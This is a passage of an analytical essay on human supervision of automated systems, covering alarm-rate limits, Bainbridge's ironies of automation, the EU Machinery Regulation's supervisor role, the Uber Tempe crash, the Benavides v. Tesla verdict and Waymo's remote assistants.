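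ISA-18.2, first issued in 2009, gives similar figures for each operator. About six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an "alarm flood". If the two operators at Milford Haven had divided their alarms evenly, each would have received 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the flood threshold.

Such low numbers are reasonable because alarms take time to handle. If each alarm takes five minutes to understand and deal with, six an hour take up 30 minutes, and 12 take up the whole hour, leaving the operator no time for anything else, including the planned work of the shift.

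Both documents are guidance on designing alarm systems, and neither covers blame. But they support the principle that an employer can assign a person only as much supervision as that person is able to do. If a company gives an operator 125 alarms in ten minutes, the operator can't respond to each one, so a written duty to do so is meaningless, and whoever designed the job is responsible for the failure.

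The principle does not excuse an overloaded operator from everything. A person who can't deal with 125 separate alarms can still press a shutdown button, if the employer has made clear when to press it and won't punish them for the lost production. A rule such as "shut down if you no longer know where the liquid is going" gives the operator a duty they can carry out.

Alarm rates are also an incomplete measure of what people can handle. One difficult alarm may need more attention than ten easy ones, and a company could reach its target by switching off alarms that operators need. The overnight coding agent asked only two questions in eight hours, far below any limit, but the second reached someone who was asleep. If the firm had required approval for each of the agent's 400 actions, the developer would have received more than eight requests every ten minutes, about four times the maximum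 manageable rate in ISA-18.2. However, a request to read a file is usually easier to handle than a refinery alarm.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Cutting the number of alarms leaves another difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She writes that designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but the designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. Operators also keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In an automated plant, these are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

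Operators gradually lose the skill needed to take over a process if they don't use it. An operator who has controlled a process by hand for years makes small, well-timed adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same person may over-correct and then have to wait to see the effect of each change. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and under less pressure than usual.

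Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge points out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would lack that experience.

An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and may have to make the first decisions with very little information.

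The alternative is to watch closely enough to be ready at any moment, but people are bad at this. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has to judge whether those decisions are right without being able to reproduce them.

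Together, these points explain why the operator who must handle the rare hard cases has little practice at them. The more reliable the automation, the fewer chances the operator has to learn, and the worse the situation is likely to be when they have to step in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

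Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if manual control is too risky. She admits that no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so operators also need general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Automatic shutdown is another remedy where it is cheap and safe.

Automation can prevent many routine errors while making the remaining failures harder to handle, so none of this shows that it makes plants more dangerous overall. The operators at Milford Haven had been struggling with the plant for hours, so their problem was lack of practice at a long upset, not boredom. Lapses of attention matter more for people who watch a vehicle that nearly always drives well.

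The argument does affect what an employer can fairly expect of an operator. A company that gives someone nothing to do for a year and then blames them for taking over clumsily has caused much of the problem. It has a duty to train the operator long before the operator has to intervene.

### Two kinds of operator in the Machinery Regulation

Control room guidance is mainly for companies that run plants, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is mainly for companies that make and sell machines. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. The directive was written on the assumption that a moving machine had a driver,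 who rode on it, walked beside it or guided it by remote control.

The Regulation defines an operator as the person or persons "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving machinery". By this definition, someone who wipes down a packing machine is one of its operators. The definition is broad because its main purpose is to identify the people whom the manufacturer must keep safe and comfortable, not the one person responsible for what the machine does.

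The same law also uses the term "economic operator" for the manufacturer, its authorised representative, the importer or the distributor. These companies might never run the machine themselves. The employer that buys and uses the machine is not on that list, and as a company it doesn't easily fit the other definition, which describes people doing hands-on work.

The Regulation adds a third role, the *supervisor*, who is a person responsible for supervising *autonomous mobile machinery*. Such machinery has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". Examples might include a weeding robot in a field or a driverless truck in a warehouse. The Regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, which have their own EU rules. A software agent with no machine attached does not count as machinery.

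The Regulation leaves unclear whether a supervisor is also an operator. It calls a driver "an operator responsible for the movement of machinery" but a supervisor only "a person". Still, a supervisor who restarts a robot or moves it out of the way is surely operating or moving machinery in the ordinary sense. This matters because some protections, including the rules on fatigue and stress, refer to operators.

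### What the supervisor can see and do

If a walker enters a field where a farmer is supervising a weeding robot from the farmhouse, the robot has to respond without relying on the farmer. The European Union requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work in an enclosed zone with a protected perimeter, or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both.

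The farmer performs a "supervisory function", which the Regulation describes as non-permanent remote surveillance. The machine must send the farmer enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the farmer to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

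Under the Regulation, the farmer can use the supervisory function only to remotely stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association, presents the supervisor as a possibility. This fits the Regulation, which requires a supervisory function only "where relevant", so a manufacturer may decide that some machines need no supervisor.

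These limits keep the supervisor from becoming a remote driver. They also rule out the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, in which a person must watch constantly in case the machine fails to protect someone. Under a separate ergonomics rule, manufacturers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

One rule seems badly drafted: the machine may accept the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This makes sense for commands to start or move, but the wording also covers commands to stop. Read literally, it would prevent the farmer from stopping the robot remotely after its camera failed, when a stop might be most useful. The machine's own safety functions should cover this case. The law separately requires emergency stop devices on most machines, but a farmer in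 the farmhouse would be too far away to press a button on the robot.

An active supervisory function also doesn't guarantee an attentive supervisor. The definition doesn't require the robot to detect that the farmer has fallen asleep with the screen on. But self-learning machines with varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", whether or not anyone is watching. This limit is the physical counterpart of blocking a coding agent's outside connections.

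### The 2026 amendment

The version of the Regulation consolidated to 29 May 2026 lists only one earlier amendment, from October 2024, which concerns goods needed in a crisis. A more important change came in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It changes which law governs AI in machinery but keeps the definitions of operator and supervisor.

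Under the original plan, an AI system used as a safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. Under the amendment, most of those high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

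The list does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When AI is high-risk only because of its role in a machine, the manufacturer will still have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act will therefore not require the employer to appoint a suitable person. Workplace safety law may impose a similar duty, though in more general terms.

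In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the amendment on behalf of workers. They imagine a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that accountability must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. EUROGIP is more neutral. It describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but agrees that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

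Their worry about records has some basis in the existing Regulation. Self-learning systems must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year, but only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks. The rule gives a driver facing blame for the collision no right to the data.

### What a supervisor needs before owing anything

The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machines, so any duty on the supervisor must come from another source, such as an employment contract or national safety law. But its requirements are a good guide to which duties an employer could reasonably impose.

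| A duty the employer might assign | What the manufacturer must first build |
|---|---|
| Know what the machine is doing | A complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position |
| Respond to danger | Alerts for situations that need the supervisor |
| Stop the machine or make it safe | Remote commands that work, within the permitted limits |
| Restart it only when the area is clear | A view of the working area, and commands that depend on having one |

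A supervisor who receives no alert has no duty to respond, unless they knew of the danger some other way. The manufacturer has to make the machine protect the walker rather than rely on the supervisor to notice the danger, because the law does not require the supervisor to be watching when the walker appears.

The Regulation's rules on the supervisory function set no maximum number of machines per person, so an employer can overload a supervisor even if every robot complies with the law. A robot that sends one alert an hour is easy to supervise. But if an employer puts one person in charge of 20 such robots, that person receives 20 alerts an hour, well above the 12 that ISA-18.2 treats as the most an operator can manage.

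## The person told to watch: Uber's test driver and Tesla's Autopilot

The Machinery Regulation tries to keep people's safety from depending on a supervisor's constant attention. Uber's self-driving test programme in Arizona depended on that attention. The car did all the driving, while a person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the software the whole time and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

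The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report uses "operator" for Vasquez but also describes the car as operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing the software. The first usage fits the supervision test, and the second fits the organisation test.

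### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The NTSB's timeline combines the car's data with video of Vasquez from an in-car camera.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar, classified her as a vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
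| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, not moving | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle directly in its path and an emergency, but held back from braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
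| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from 44 mph, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software repeatedly failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each predicted to stay still or travel along its own lane. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

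Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for this, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. However, Uber's software was not designed to account for them.

### Emergency braking

The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision seemed to require harder or more abrupt braking than its limits allowed, the software waited one second. Uber included the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

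If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate the system's performance, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research in Britain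 also found that a standard XC90 would stop in time or slow down substantially.

In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Vasquez was looking down then, so an alarm might have made her look up a second and a half earlier than she did. The NTSB concluded that switching off these systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection. Uber's decisions about braking had left Vasquez as the main protection in an emergency.

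### What an attentive driver could have done

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was entering the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her. That is little time to notice a person in dark clothes at night and react, but Uber's rules required drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

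But Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her.

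The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to address *automation complacency*, the decline in people's monitoring when a system rarely fails, as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In naming a probable cause, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil damages claims.

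### From two people to one

When Vasquez began training in 2017, each test car carried two people. The driver watched the road, and a second person sat alongside with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told the NTSB that having one person per car let it run more cars.

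The tablet made the notes easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to enter them. The change also removed someone who might have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. The NTSB found that the change had increased the demands on the driver and reduced the protection against mistakes.

The cameras inside the cars could have made up for some of this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked footage and found that 18 drivers had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors said they rarely reviewed footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

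Finding 18 violations with so few checks suggests that more than one driver was using a phone. Uber had a rule against this and the means to enforce it, and its managers should have known that drivers were breaking it. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited drivers to four hours per shift behind the wheel. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber changed the job title from "vehicle operator" to "mission specialist", but the person in the driver's seat still had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

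### Watching a system that rarely fails

The NTSB describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industry. In one of these studies, published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in 30-minute flight simulation sessions while an automatic system monitored the engine for faults. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the faults that the automation missed.

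When monitoring the engine was the participants' only task, however, they noticed those faults very well. This counts against Vasquez's defence, because she had not needed to do anything on the tablet in the 19 minutes before the crash, so watching was effectively her only task until she put on a television show. But the experiment is only a rough guide to her job. She worked whole shifts, while its sessions lasted half an hour, which is about the limit Bainbridge gave for effective visual attention.

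Taking over also takes time. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car at about 70 mph. Without an emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally took longer if they were reading when the request came. Drivers react faster when they can see a hazard, so they would take over sooner in most emergencies. But even the fastest time in the study was about ten times as long as the 0.2 seconds between Uber's alert and the impact. Vasquez started steering about a second after she looked up.

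This evidence supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber more clearly than its explanation of Vasquez's behaviour. The NTSB called her long distraction a "typical effect" of automation complacency. But the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention can't simply have drifted during that trip. If complacency was the cause, it must have built up earlier, perhaps over the 73 times she had already completed the route with the software driving.

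Visual Expert criticises the agency from the other direction, arguing that its conclusion about Vasquez contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. But the two can be reconciled, because a person may be bad at watching for hours and still be able to leave a phone in a bag.

### The criminal case

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so its prosecutors passed the charging decision to Yavapai County, also in Arizona. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video probably did not show the events accurately.

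Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. ABC15's *Backup driver charged with negligent homicide in deadly Tempe self-driving Uber crash* quotes the county attorney, Allister Adel, as saying that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to "control and operate that vehicle safely". Adel was treating Vasquez as an ordinary driver, although the software had been controlling the car.

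In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. This is the supervision test, which describes her position much better than Adel's statement did.

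Her lawyers said instead that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, she was looking away from the road for work rather than entertainment, and Uber's share of the blame would be larger. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested this account. Her lawyers also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

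*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to the alert, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one, and an attentive driver would have had a few seconds to react. The commentary classifies the car as Level 3 on SAE International's J3016 scale, where a person need not supervise and can wait for a request to take over. Vasquez would have had a far better defence if that had been her role. But the NTSB says Uber was aiming for Level 4, and J3016 allows that a test driver may have to supervise a prototype whatever its intended level.

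### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with a complex automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. When the system fails, the public and the authorities may hold the nearest human responsible even though that person had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

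One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and a substitute reading misled the operators. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the automation handed control back to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

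Elish doesn't think the operator gets blamed in every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't tell from the machine that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had already put the fault on the manufacturer. She expects blame to fall on the operator mainly right after a highly publicised accident. This fits the early response in Tempe, where the police chief said within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. The NTSB released its preliminary findings about the software two months later.

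Elish wrote about Tempe before the final report or any charge against Vasquez, and questioned whether the safety driver's role was appropriate at all. The final report makes Vasquez a less convincing example than the operators at Three Mile Island. Those operators tried to understand the reactor from misleading information, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, told her not to use a phone and paid her to watch. She had limited control over the software, but enough control over the car to have a good chance of preventing the death.

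Accepting a duty doesn't always make someone blameworthy for failing at it, because people can accept duties that nobody could perform. Vasquez's job required her to put her phone away, which was easy, and to watch closely for a whole shift while almost nothing went wrong, which was probably beyond most people. She failed to put the phone away. If she had been looking at the road with her mind elsewhere and noticed Herzberg a second too late, blaming her would have been much harder to justify, and Elish's idea would have fitted the case well.

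The idea does fit the way the authorities divided the blame. Uber chose to delay emergency braking, switch off the Volvo's protection, remove the second person and leave the footage largely unwatched. It remains responsible for those choices even though Vasquez was guilty. Polk may have had good legal reasons for not charging the company, since carelessness by an organisation is not necessarily a crime, but as a result only the person with the least say over those arrangements faced criminal charges.

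### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide the blame by percentage, as one in Florida did in August 2025 over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

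McGee settled with the victims, and the case against Tesla went to trial. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury found that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make driver inattention possible. Jurors assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together, these sums are Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total is therefore about $243 million, although the jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla.

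Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. Both points help explain why McGee received the larger share of the blame, but they don't clear Tesla, because a manufacturer that sells a system needing constant supervision can expect some owners to stop supervising. Two years before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers of similar systems to develop better ways of detecting and alerting inattentive drivers, after a Tesla driver died using Autopilot in Florida in 2016.

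McGee and Vasquez both looked away from a road they were supposed to be watching, but Uber had much more power over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. Tesla sold McGee a car, and he decided when and where to use it. Uber trained Vasquez, chose her route and hours, decided that she would work alone and had a camera pointed at her. If 33% of the blame was a fair share for Tesla, a jury applying the same reasoning to the Tempe crash could well have given Uber more. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided its share.

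The Florida verdict is not final. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to set the verdict aside, partly because it objects to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the car industry.

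Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked for a reversal or a new trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court refuses both, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is $42.6 million, so the cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. It would not change how the jury divided fault between Tesla and McGee.

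## Answering a vehicle's questions from a distance: Waymo's remote assistants

Uber and Tesla expected the person in the driver's seat to watch the road the whole time. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody in that seat and doesn't ask anyone to watch them continuously from elsewhere. When a vehicle encounters something unclear, it sends a question to a *remote assistant*, who usually answers within seconds and then moves on to another vehicle. Waymo calls these answers advice. One morning in Austin, Texas, a Waymo vehicle acted on a one-word answer and drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

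### A one-word answer in Austin

These facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that the agency may still change. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus, were extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

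Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus without a crash. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its signals, so the assistant had answered the question that determined whether the Waymo could legally move.

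The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, although School Bus Fleet titled its 2026 article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*. That headline fits Elish's prediction that early blame tends to fall on the nearest human. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the agency has added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. The safety engineer Phil Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

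Waymo's vehicles had been passing school buses before any remote assistant's answer was involved. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to a software change. Vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would determine that they might be blocking it, and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between September and November 2025, and finished updating the software on 17 November.

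In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is confidential in the regulator's filing, so outsiders can't work out what share involved a wrong answer from a person.

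### How a request works

Seven companies described this kind of work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The published set opens with a reply from Aurora, a self-driving truck company (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), and includes a ten-page letter from Waymo.

According to Waymo's letter, the vehicle's software contacts remote assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system then finds a free assistant the company has certified for that type of request. The assistant can check the vehicle's cameras and sensors, and the question may be multiple-choice, as ABC15 reports. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is empty or clean, while in others the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle.

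The software keeps driving, or keeps the vehicle stopped, while it waits for an answer. Waymo says that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

The vehicle can also reject an assistant's answer. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's description of the job, gives an example in which an assistant reports that the left lane is open. The software compares this report with its own sensor data, and if the two conflict, it can ask again or keep the vehicle where it is. Waymo's letter describes a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

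Some of Waymo's assistants also deal with collisions and the police. They work on its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the vehicle directions to move to the kerb. The team also has a tool that can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

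### Forty-three vehicles for each assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the letter, reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

Waymo's assistants answer vehicles' questions but don't watch the vehicles, which would be impossible for one person with 43 of them. Their workload therefore depends on how often the vehicles need an answer. Each week, seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work and Waymo's vehicles complete about 400,000 trips, or about 34 for each hour of work. Each assistant would receive a question every 106 seconds if every trip produced one for a person to answer, or about every 18 minutes if one trip in ten did.

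The higher rate is almost three times ISA-18.2's limit of 12 alarms an hour, but a question that takes ten seconds to answer is far less work than a refinery alarm, so even that rate might be reasonable. People outside Waymo can't tell whether the workload is reasonable because they don't know how often the vehicles send questions.

Waymo's published median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, so a picture and the reply to it take roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit. At 35 mph, a vehicle covers 15 feet in 0.3 seconds and 26 feet in 0.5. That delay would seriously handicap someone steering the vehicle, but it matters much less to someone answering a stopped car's question about a stopped bus. It probably doesn't explain the wrong answer in Austin.

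### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles request help and how often the help changes what a vehicle does. All seven refused to say how often assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their replies.

They gave various reasons. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo said that the data were trade secrets, and that the raw number of requests was "not material" because its software resolves most of them alone. The latter is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions end with a person changing the vehicle's plan. That figure avoids the problem, and Waymo withheld it too. Motional was a little more open, and said that unusual stationary obstacles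 had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%.

Markey's report also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies to use assistants overseas, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Road rules differ between countries, but Waymo says it trains these assistants on the rules that apply where its cars drive. The Austin case gives this criticism little support, because the assistant who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

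Six of the companies say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles or have never done so in service. Tesla says in its letter that its staff can take direct control as a last resort, to move a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. While driving, they meet even the strict version of the control test, and SAE International would call them remote drivers.

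### When hundreds of vehicles ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the reply.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The vehicles had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some vehicles stood at junctions with dark signals while waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

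Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide. If that many had worked only on these vehicles, each would have had about 12. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving itself away, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of slow replies.

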